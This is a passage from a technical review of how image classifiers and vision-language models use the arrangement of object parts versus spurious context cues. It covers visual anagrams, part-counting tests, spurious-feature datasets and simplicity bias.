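Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that a network could pass only by using the arrangement of an image's parts. They built it from visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

Doshi and colleagues used a diffusion model to make 72 pairs of pictures from nine kinds of animal. Such a model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text. For a pair showing a wolf and an elephant, the model estimated at each step what noise to remove to turn the current picture into a wolf. It also rearranged the pieces into the second order and estimated what noise to remove to turn that version into an elephant. The program then put the second estimate back into the first order and added it to the first estimate, so that every piece gradually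 came to suit both animals.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. With *N* pairs, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the pictures in a pair, *y*₁ and *y*₂ their labels and *f* the model,

score = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂].

The bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing among nine animals gives (1/9)², or 1/81, about 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would score 0, because it would give both pictures the same label. Suppressing texture doesn't help, because both pictures contain the same texture.

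The 86 models covered most of the designs in use, and their scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly human.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.61% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | about 76% | 16.67% |
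| BagNets | Labelled pictures | 41–61% | 1.38–5.5% |

SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the supervised ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 pairs and the supervised network solved 17. A gap of a few points could be chance with so few pairs, but this one is far too large for that. So ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can use the arrangement of an object's parts, and the transformer architecture alone isn't enough to produce that ability.

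People tested for comparison saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose among nine icons. The best models came close to the human score. Stylised training, adversarial training and a method that turns off all but the most active units each raised shape bias but left the anagram score roughly unchanged. Across all models, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores.

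Patches in a ViT exchange information only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues restricted attention to test how far that information has to travel. In DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, they let each patch draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, at one stage of the network at a time. The anagram score dropped steeply when they did this in the middle layers, but barely changed when they instead blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones. Early and late layers depended much less on distant patches. The supervised ViT-B/16 was less affected by the loss of long-range attention, but its score started at only 23.61%, so it had less room to fall.

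Another experiment, which needed no labels and also worked for CNNs, compared the lists of numbers that a network computes for two pictures. The pairs shared either their pieces (a wolf and its elephant anagram), only the animal (two wolves made of different pieces), or neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, a large model trained on pictures and text, pictures with the same pieces were the most alike. Just past the middle of the network, the animal began to affect how alike they were. By the end, the two wolves were the most alike, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, even in the last layer, a wolf resembled the elephant made of the same pieces more than it resembled another wolf.

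Networks with higher anagram scores also tend to rely more on the foreground object and less on the background. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The models differ in many ways at once, and broader training could improve both abilities separately, so the correlation doesn't show that using the whole object reduces a network's need for the surroundings. The score's even stronger correlation with resistance to visual noise, at 0.81, makes a common cause more likely, because noise resistance has no obvious connection to the arrangement of parts.

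### How much the anagram score proves

The text prompts for the anagrams specified a painting with a "simple black paint texture on a grey background". ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while the web pictures used to train SigLIP and EVA-CLIP include plenty of paintings. A ResNet-50 might therefore fail because it can't recognise painted animals, even if it is sensitive to how parts are arranged. Requiring two correct answers magnifies such a weakness. A model that got each picture right half the time, independently, would score 25%, slightly more than the supervised ViT-B/16. One could check this by having the same diffusion model paint ordinary animals, without the anagram constraint, and measuring how many each network can name.

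The similarity experiment partly answers this objection, since it doesn't depend on ResNet-50 finding the right name. But an unfamiliar style could also obscure the features that distinguish one painted animal from another. The low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones, because a model can't solve 56 of 72 pairs without using arrangement, but it can fail for several reasons.

The models also classified the pictures in different ways. SigLIP compared each picture with text descriptions of the categories, while ResNet-50 and most of the others used classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For these classifiers, Doshi and colleagues scored each animal by the highest logit among its labels. The difference in method probably didn't determine the results, because EVA-CLIP G/14 used an ImageNet classifier and matched SigLIP's 77.78%.

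A high score doesn't show that a network uses the whole animal. Doshi and colleagues use BagNet's near-chance results to rule out "border hacking", in which a network recognises the animal from small features where two pieces meet. The results do this only for features up to 33 pixels wide. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, and an animal's head may extend over several of them, so a network that put together a wolf's head from four neighbouring pieces and ignored the body would get the picture right. The attention experiment shows that DINOv2 needs patches more than two steps apart, but that is still much less than the whole animal. The test also has no picture for which the right response is "no animal". The second picture in a pair is a proper elephant, so a model never has to reject a jumbled wolf. In section 1's terms, a model that passes has configural sensitivity but could still give part-only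 responses.

The ability may also be specific to familiar objects. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested 26 image encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on simple scenes. For example, an encoder's output for a red circle to the left of a green square should be closer to its output for a blue circle to the left of a yellow square than to its outputs for pictures with the shapes in other places. Guessing would score 25%. SigLIP scored 12.8% and the EVA-CLIP models 9–12.6%, so something about the wrong pictures must have made their outputs more similar to the original's. DINOv2-B/14 scored 30.2%. The best result, 44.6%, came from Barlow Twins, a ResNet-50 trained without labels so that its output numbers duplicate each other as little as possible.

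This nearly reverses the ranking from the anagrams. Unlike the anagram test, Chung and Kim's test compared the encoders' outputs directly, without a classifier. A low score means that arrangement has little effect on how similar two outputs are, but a trained classifier might still be able to extract the arrangement. But on the simpler question of whether two pictures have the same arrangement, SigLIP scored exactly 50%, which is chance, and DINOv2-B/14 scored 74.6%. The most likely explanation is that SigLIP has learned what wolves and elephants look like as wholes, but has not learned a general way to represent which things are where in a picture.

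### Fog, fish and jigsaws

*Semantic Apertures* tests networks on black shapes instead of paintings, and they rank in a similar order to the one on the anagrams. SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, named 65.1% of the shapes and DINOv2-B/14 named 55.4%, compared with 31.8% for a supervised ViT-B/16 and 32.2% for ResNet-50. Black shapes are also unlike ImageNet photographs, so the unfamiliarity of the images remains a concern. In the main test, each shape becomes a clear area in a fogged mirror, and part of an unrelated scene shows through it. SigLIP2's accuracy fell to 23.1%, and the other seven networks fell to between 0.2% and 6.1%.

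Much of this drop probably has little to do with shape. In a matched series of pictures, DINOv2 fell from 54.2% to 15.0% when the fog had only plain grey behind it, before any competing scene was added. Vadaei and colleagues also scrambled the clear area by moving tiles, rows or columns, without changing its total size. The correct arrangement still gave the networks more evidence for the correct object than the scrambled ones did. So the networks keep some sensitivity to structure even when their final answer is wrong, although scrambling also changes the edges somewhat.

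Vision-language models did much better than the image encoders. On 498 of the mirror pictures, with ten possible answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was right 51.6% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3% and people 69.9%. Seven of the image encoders scored between 3.8% and 30.2% on nearly the same pictures and choices. At least one current model was therefore better at recognising objects from shape alone than people who answered through an online form.

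Geometric figures are another way to remove texture. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), by Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, compared networks with people on 11 four-sided figures, from a square to a completely irregular one. People had searched for the odd one out among such figures, and their speed and accuracy show how different any two look. The differences between figures in the best networks had a correlation of nearly 0.9 with the human ones. A model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached 0.68. Networks trained on the standard ImageNet pictures did worse than this model, and those trained on two billion captioned pictures did better. The size of the training set predicted the match with people far better than the number of parameters or the choice between CNN and transformer. Pajot and colleagues used whichever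 layer of each network fitted people best, which somewhat overstates the match, since the network's outputs may not depend on that layer.

Their hardest task is closer to the bicycle problem. It used 24 objects and faces, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a composition of simple shapes, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle. An ellipse doesn't look like any part of a fish, so a network has to identify the fish by how the shapes fit together. The networks still did worse than people on this task.

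Jigsaw tests require a model to restore the correct arrangement of pieces, not just recognise it. For *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut photographs into numbered, interlocking pieces and asked five leading vision-language models where each piece belonged. In a 4 × 4 puzzle, random placement puts 6.25% of pieces in the right position. GPT-5.5 placed 69.65% correctly, while the other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.2, scored at chance. In an 8 × 8 puzzle, GPT-5.5's score fell to 4%.

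These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of vision. A model has to keep track of 16 or 64 numbered pieces and report a position for each, and it could fail at this even if it can tell that a picture is jumbled. High scores are ambiguous too. After training on such puzzles, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B placed over 97% of the pieces correctly on the 4 × 4 grid, but only 10% when the pieces had straight edges, because it had learned to match tabs with slots and made little use of the picture.

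*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested four open vision-language models on single visual judgements and on tasks that combine them. The models did well when they had to answer one simple question immediately. For example, they picked the complete form of a partly covered shape from four options 73–81% of the time, a basic version of the amodal completion described in section 1. They did worse when asked which side of a picture of partly covered coloured shapes contained more red circles, which requires completing each shape, matching it with its colour and counting. Average accuracy was 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. It rose to 75.5% when the models could write out their reasoning first, although one of the four got slightly worse. These models, at least, seem to have more difficulty combining the judgements than making them.

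### Five-legged dogs and three-legged cats

All the tests so far keep an object's parts, or at least its outline. A test that adds or removes a part needs questions about the parts, because "dog" is still the correct label for a dog with three legs.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to give 91 animals one extra leg and asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, but they were right for only 1.01% of the three-legged birds and 2.50% of the five-legged mammals. They usually gave the normal number. They also did badly when asked simply whether this was an animal with four legs, so counting was not the only problem.

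Newer models do better but are still far from reliable. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models to choose the number of parts from four options. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People, who saw each picture for only a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

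| Model | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not listed here | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not listed here | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, but two open models clearly beat it on the altered ones. A correct answer on a normal picture doesn't show whether a model counted a rabbit's ears or just recognised a rabbit and answered "two". The models often seem to do the latter, since 77% of their wrong answers on altered pictures were the normal number for that animal or object.

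Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results doesn't directly measure progress, because Alzahrani and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, covered 379 subjects instead of only animals, and often made bigger changes than a single extra leg. Accuracy on altered pictures also varied a lot by subject, with 82% for housing and 20% for bugs.

The models did much worse with missing parts than with added ones. They gave the normal number of parts 64–67% of the time when the picture lacked one, as with a four-legged animal shown with three legs, and 22–36% of the time when it had extra parts. An extra tail is visible in the picture, whereas a missing leg, like the missing bicycle frame that BagNet overlooks, can be detected only by looking at the rest of the object.

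However, the cause looks different from BagNet's. These models seem to identify the whole object and then report the parts it should have, whereas BagNet goes from parts to a label. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the prompt doesn't trigger the error. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A warning that some pictures had been altered also raised accuracy. Removing the background gave Vo and colleagues a larger gain, 21 points across their whole set of altered pictures.

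Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning switched off, which may underestimate what the models can do in ordinary use. Switching it on for four open models raised average accuracy by only 3.8 points. At least some of the information does seem to reach the models. They paid less attention to the relevant parts when they mistakenly gave the normal number, and artificially strengthening that attention made such mistakes less common.

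## Do networks report an object when only its usual surroundings are present?

The tench, a large fish, is one of ImageNet's classes. When Brendel and Bethge looked at the image patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for this class, they often found human fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers tend to hold a tench up to the camera, so fingers predict the label very well in these photographs.

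BagNet adds up its patch scores, so the fingers contribute to the response. They may not be enough to produce it on their own, because a photograph of an angler's empty hands might still score higher for some other class. A cue can contribute to thousands of correct answers without ever causing a wrong one. To find out whether a network responds to the surroundings alone, researchers have to show it the surroundings without the object.

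### Feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all of ImageNet's classes for cues that are sufficient on their own for a network to report the class. They started from the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks. Just before its output, this network represents each picture *x* as 2,048 numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight for "hummingbird" gives 2,048 products, written *ψ*(*x*). The hummingbird logit is the sum of these products plus a constant.

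Neuhaus and colleagues recorded these products for every training picture of a hummingbird. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions *v*₁, *v*₂, … in which a set of measurements varies most. If *ψ̄* is the average of the products over those pictures, component *l* adds

α_l(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *v*_l) × ⟨*ψ*(*x*) − *ψ̄*, *v*_l⟩

to the logit, where the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The logit equals a constant plus all the α_l. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures, and another 15% show part of one. These pictures differ from the rest in a consistent way, so the feeder ends up with a component of its own.

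To see what a component responded to, the team slightly altered a plain grey image to make α_l as large as possible. They used an adversarially trained network because this method produces meaningless noise with an ordinary one. For each class, a researcher looked at the ten components whose altered images the network assigned to the class most confidently, along with the five training pictures with the highest α_l. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the altered image mainly showed something other than the object, the training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and heatmaps showed the evidence mostly outside the object. Each class took about 45 seconds. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 230 classes remained.

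To test the cues on real photographs, the team then sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l, and two people picked out those that contained the cue but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, including graffiti without a freight car, eucalyptus leaves without a koala and jets of water without a fireboat. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so many of the hummingbird pictures instead show red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate.

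Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers gave it the label of the missing object. Its 7,500 real photographs therefore show that such cues can be enough to produce the label. They can't show how often a feeder leads to "hummingbird", because the dataset leaves out photographs that failed this test. A smaller check by Neuhaus and colleagues avoids this problem. They gathered ten photographs of feeders without using a network to select them, and their ResNet-50 labelled six "hummingbird". It also labelled eight of ten canal scenes "gondola" and seven of ten American flags "flagpole". These samples are tiny, and the network gets only 57% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, so the rates may not carry over to better networks.

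ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so "hummingbird" may be the closest available label. But some of the photographs show bees on a feeder, and all four classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. In those photographs, the feeder influenced the label more than the bees did.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested stronger networks, measuring how well the probability of "hummingbird", for example, separates hummingbirds from feeders. Their score is the chance that a random picture with the object gets a higher probability than a random picture with only the cue, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the 100 classes, the score was 0.63 for their ResNet-50, 0.80 for ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate CNN, and 0.85 for a ViT-B. The same ViT-B scored 0.93 after training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Separate classes for the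 surroundings evidently help, since ImageNet-21k also has classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags.

A high score doesn't rule out context-only responses, though, because it depends only on how the pictures rank against each other. A ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pre-training scored 0.93 for "quill" but still gave that label to more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill. Its score was high because real quills got even higher probabilities. For "puck", every picture of ice hockey without a puck got the label. The puck in the training pictures is so small, and so often out of view, that the network may never have learned what one looks like.

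Neuhaus and colleagues also tested whether the spurious components cause these false alarms by removing their positive contributions to the hummingbird logit. Their ResNet-50 then gave the wrong answer for three of the ten feeders instead of six, so the components caused some of the false alarms but not all. Removing these contributions for all classes reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

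### Cutting the animal out

Editing pictures gives more control than using photographs from the web, which differ in many ways besides the missing object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a collection called ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and making several versions of each picture. For the background-only version, they cut out a box containing the object and filled the hole with tiles of the remaining background. For the mixed versions, they cut the object out along its outline and pasted it onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random one.

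| Pictures | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing among nine classes would give 11% accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes did far better on backgrounds alone, and four other networks with the same training scored 41–46%. So the surroundings are often enough for a network to label the missing object correctly, at least when it has to choose one of nine classes.

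The networks trained on the full ImageNet scored 12–21% on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the finer classes or the larger number of pictures lowered the scores, but a preliminary experiment supported neither explanation.

They also trained networks on only backgrounds, and these reached 40–50% accuracy, even on the original pictures. That result measures how much information the backgrounds contain, but it doesn't show whether a network that could see the animal would use that information.

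The mixed pictures always contain the object, so they test only whether the background contributes. Replacing a background from the right class with a random one lowered accuracy by 6–14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and by 13–22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Both kinds of picture contain traces of cutting and pasting, so this comparison is fairer than one with the originals. For about 35% of pictures, a network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. In some of these cases, the new background may have misled the network even though it didn't need the old one.

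For 87.5% of the cut-out objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. With one background from an insect picture, the network labeled 52% of the other objects "insect". No insect was present, so the background was enough to cause a false alarm even with a different object in front of it. But these backgrounds were the worst cases from a large pool, and the 87.5% figure would be lower if backgrounds were chosen at random.

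### When the model can answer "no"

Neither ImageNet-9 nor Spurious ImageNet lets a network answer that the object is missing, but vision-language models can give that answer. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) asked three of these models whether a picture contained a given object, and searched billions of web images for pictures without the object that got a "yes".

The search covered 380 kinds of object. For each, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model under test, without mentioning the object or its parts. In a second version of the search, an image generator turned each description into a picture and adjusted it until the model under test reported the object but an object detector did not. The program looked up real photographs similar to these descriptions or pictures, discarded any in which the detector flagged the object as possibly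 present, and kept those in which the model still reported the object. It then looked for more photographs like the ones it had kept, to check that the error was systematic.

This produced over 950,000 photographs in more than 19,000 clusters. One of the models, PaliGemma, reported ptarmigans on bare mountainsides and fireboats wherever there was a water cannon. Other clusters have little to do with surroundings, so the total overstates the number of responses to surroundings alone. For example, baobab trees were mistaken for sausages, probably because of their shape, and strings of beads for leopards. When people checked 3,800 of the photographs found for PaliGemma, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real.

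Augustin and colleagues turned part of the collection into a test for other models. The test has 1,341 pictures without the object, all checked by two people, and 1,341 with it. GPT-4o-mini wrongly said the object was present in 23% of the pictures without it, LLaVA-OneVision in 40%, Ovis2-8B in 55% and PaliGemma2-3B in 59%. On POPE, an older test of the same kind that uses ordinary photographs, the last three models made this mistake only 3–5% of the time.

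This is stronger evidence of sufficiency than the classifiers provide, because the models could have answered "no", which was correct. However, the rates come from difficult pictures, each of which had already fooled two other models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Those two had been wrong about only 19% and 11%, respectively, of the photographs that the search had found for other models. A model can also lower its rate of false alarms by answering "yes" less often. Among three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differed only in their language model, the one with the most false alarms was also the best at confirming objects that were present.

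### Ski poles without skiing

*DASH* covers only questions about whether an object is present. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes on a wider range of questions. For example, a model answers that a person carrying ski poles is skiing, although the person is walking. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 patterns of mistakes like this one.

Yang and colleagues began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly about pictures. They used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that came from a misleading cue, which left 1,717 cases, and people narrowed these to 194. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For example, if the question was about the weather and the answer was "sunny", only one of the scenes would include an umbrella. The image generator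 Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each description. A case stayed in the benchmark if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

These pairs show that the cue contributes to the error, but they don't isolate its effect, because the rest of the scene is still there and the correct answer is often visible too. With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model that was right 70% of the time with or without the cue would show such a gap by chance roughly one time in nine, and each pattern had three chances to pass. Since 124 of the 194 candidates passed, most of the patterns are probably genuine, but some may be due to chance.

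Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 124 original pictures, the best accuracy was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The low scores partly reflect how the questions were selected, since GPT-4o had already chosen a tempting wrong answer to each one. That selection almost entirely explains GPT-4o's own score of 15.3%. The synthetic pictures with the cue give a better measure, and accuracy on them ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. All 15 models are now more than a year old, and these figures may not hold for their successors.

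Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues and asking it to describe any before answering raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on unseen patterns | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
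|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary pictures together | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the synthetic pictures more than doubled accuracy on patterns the model had never seen, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Llama-3.2-11B gained 38 points on the new patterns and lost 17 on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because models partly rely on such shortcuts to answer them. Another possibility is that the models may have learned to avoid whichever answer seems obvious, because the obvious answer is wrong in every synthetic training picture. That rule would also work on new patterns, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. A test in which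 the cue is present and the obvious answer is correct could separate the two explanations.

### Finding cues by looking inside the network

The studies so far rely on collecting or making pictures for each cue. Other methods examine how a network processes existing pictures. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed the 196 patches of an ImageNet picture one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They could remove patches because a ViT can work with any number of them. Painting over a patch instead would have added a strange grey or black square to the picture.

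Their main measure is the largest drop in probability from removing a patch outside the object's bounding box, divided by the largest drop from removing a patch inside it. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80 without the most important patch inside the box, and to 0.86 without the most important patch outside it, the ratio is 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

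Kang and colleagues compared three networks with the same design, ViT-B/16, on 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels in the usual way, 0.68 for one pre-trained with MAE, a method in which the network fills in missing parts of pictures, and 0.35 for one pre-trained with DINO, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network without labels. The training method therefore changes how much a network relies on the surroundings. On pictures that at least one of the networks got wrong, the difference mostly disappeared, with averages of 0.83 to 0.94.

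The classes with the highest ratios included "puck", "ping-pong ball" and "space bar", whose objects can be smaller than a single patch. Some high ratios came from watermarks, and others from poor bounding boxes, such as those in pictures of rapeseed that enclose only a few of the plants in the field.

Since the object is present in all of these pictures, the ratio measures how much the surroundings contribute but can't show that the surroundings alone are enough. It may also miss cues that cover a large area. If a network uses a pasture to recognise a cow, removing one patch of grass may hardly change the probability because plenty of grass remains.

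In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tried to find cues automatically from a vision transformer's internal connections. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in each of the transformer's layers while using only about 35 of the transcoder's 6,144 features at a time. This limit encourages each feature to stand for something recognisable, such as wheels or graffiti. The transcoder's weights show how strongly a feature in one layer feeds into a feature in a later layer, regardless of the image.

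For a class such as "freight car", the method finds the late feature that most influences the logit. It then lists earlier features that are strongly connected to that feature but seldom active with it in photographs of freight cars. A feature for a real part, such as a wheel, should be active in most of those photographs, so a strong connection to a rarer feature is suspicious. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in a CNN with the help of human labellers. People still have to work out what each feature represents.

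Fingers appear in so many pictures of tench that the method could classify them as part of the fish, unless other photographs show the fish alone. Chen and colleagues combined three image collections to reduce this risk. The method may also produce false positives because, as they note, features that rarely occur together can have strong connections for unrelated reasons.

To check that the connections matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important earlier features for a class with their average values. For CLIP, this lowered accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random features didn't lower it. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset in which birds usually appear against a matching background of land or water. Suppressing the features specific to one type of background raised CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%, but lowered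 it on landbirds over land from 98% to 95%. Both experiments show that the features contribute to the answer, but neither tests a background without a bird. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps of connections don't fully capture cause and effect.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks also pick up traces of image compression and camera settings. People can hardly see these traces, whereas they can recognise graffiti or a feeder once a method points to it. When the researchers tied the compression settings of ImageNet's training pictures more closely to the classes, a ResNet-50 relied more on compression traces and did worse on the original test pictures.

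## Why does training produce part detectors?

Training repeatedly produces networks that look for wheels, beaks or bird feeders, even though nobody tells them to. Relying on such cues may never cause errors on the training pictures, the cues may be easier to learn than whole objects, or the network's design may prevent it from representing how parts fit together. The first cause would require different pictures, the second a different training procedure, and the third a different kind of network.

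### Combinations that never occur

In the invented scoring from section 2, a wheel gave 4 points of evidence for "bicycle", a frame 3 and a saddle 2. Suppose one network outputs "bicycle" whenever the total reaches 8, and another does so only when a frame joins two wheels.

| Picture | In the training set? | Points rule | Joined-frame rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bicycle | Yes | 13, "bicycle" | "bicycle" |
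| Dog on a lawn | Yes | 0, no | no |
| Bicycle parts, scattered | Never | 13, "bicycle" | no |
| Five loose wheels | Never | 20, "bicycle" | no |
| Two wheels and a saddle, no frame | Never | 10, "bicycle" | no |

Both rules classify every training picture correctly, so ERM gives no reason to choose between them. Only pictures like those in the last three rows could provide one.

Real image collections are less tidy. ImageNet has classes for car wheels and unicycles, which teach a network that a single wheel isn't enough to identify a bicycle. But training also rewards a network for accepting parts when the rest of the object is hidden. If a bench hides a bicycle's frame but leaves both wheels visible, the label is still "bicycle". The points rule gets this picture right, with 8 points, while the joined-frame rule gets it wrong.

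Good measurements of how much counterexamples matter come from studies of backgrounds rather than parts. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on equal-sized versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the "wrong" background. They then tested it on the same birds against both backgrounds.

| Training birds on the wrong background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
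|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

When the background didn't match the bird, the network trained without counterexamples scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background usually outweighed the bird. The network still classified some of these birds correctly, which Le and colleagues take as evidence that it had also learned core features.

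ISIC, a real medical dataset of skin photographs, has the same kind of gap. Nearly half of its pictures of benign spots contain a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones do. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of the malignant spots without a patch, but only 37% when researchers inserted patches into malignant pictures.

Missing counterexamples clearly matter, but they don't explain two results in the Waterbirds table. In the bottom row, bird and background predicted the training labels equally well, so training error can't explain why the network relied on the background. In the 5% row, the training set contained about 240 counterexamples. The network got close to 99% of its training pictures right, so it must have fitted most of them, yet it misclassified more than half of the new waterbirds on land. This is possible because a large network can memorise a few exceptions one by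 one and still rely on the rule they contradict.

### Digits above trucks

Researchers often explain such results by simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions that fit the data. Many had credited this bias with making networks work well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label.

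Researchers made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every 0 was above a car and every 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training on 50,000 of these pictures, four CNNs, including a ResNet-50, classified new ones perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the logits barely changed, so the networks were just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. One of the four networks could learn to tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without any digits, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

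In the team's artificial data, each feature is a single number, and a feature is simple or complex depending on how many cuts it takes to separate the two classes. For the simple feature, one class lies above 0.1 and the other below −0.1, so one cut is enough. For a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, which takes four or six cuts. A network trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones used only the simple one. Without the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

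In the most informative version, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Six small networks reached 94–95% accuracy on new data, but shuffling the simple feature reduced this to 50%. About one training example in twenty contradicted the simple feature, yet the networks still ignored the complex ones, so a lack of counterexamples can't be the whole cause. The networks got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had again fitted many exceptions without learning the complex features that explained them. An extensive search over training settings didn't help on this dataset. Combining several networks and adversarial training didn't help either, at least on the datasets the team tested.

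A digit and a truck are separate things, whereas a wheel is part of the arrangement that makes a bicycle. A network can hardly detect that a frame joins two wheels without first detecting wheels and frames, so the arrangement should be harder to learn than the parts. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which compared parts with their arrangement. Farahat and colleagues make a similar connection, saying that the easiest features for a network are usually the most local.

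### How an early feature slows down the others

The logistic loss suggests why a network might stop at the easy feature. With two classes, let *z* be the lead of the correct class's logit. The probability of the correct class is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), the loss is −log *p*, and its slope is

∂loss/∂*z* = −(1 − *p*).

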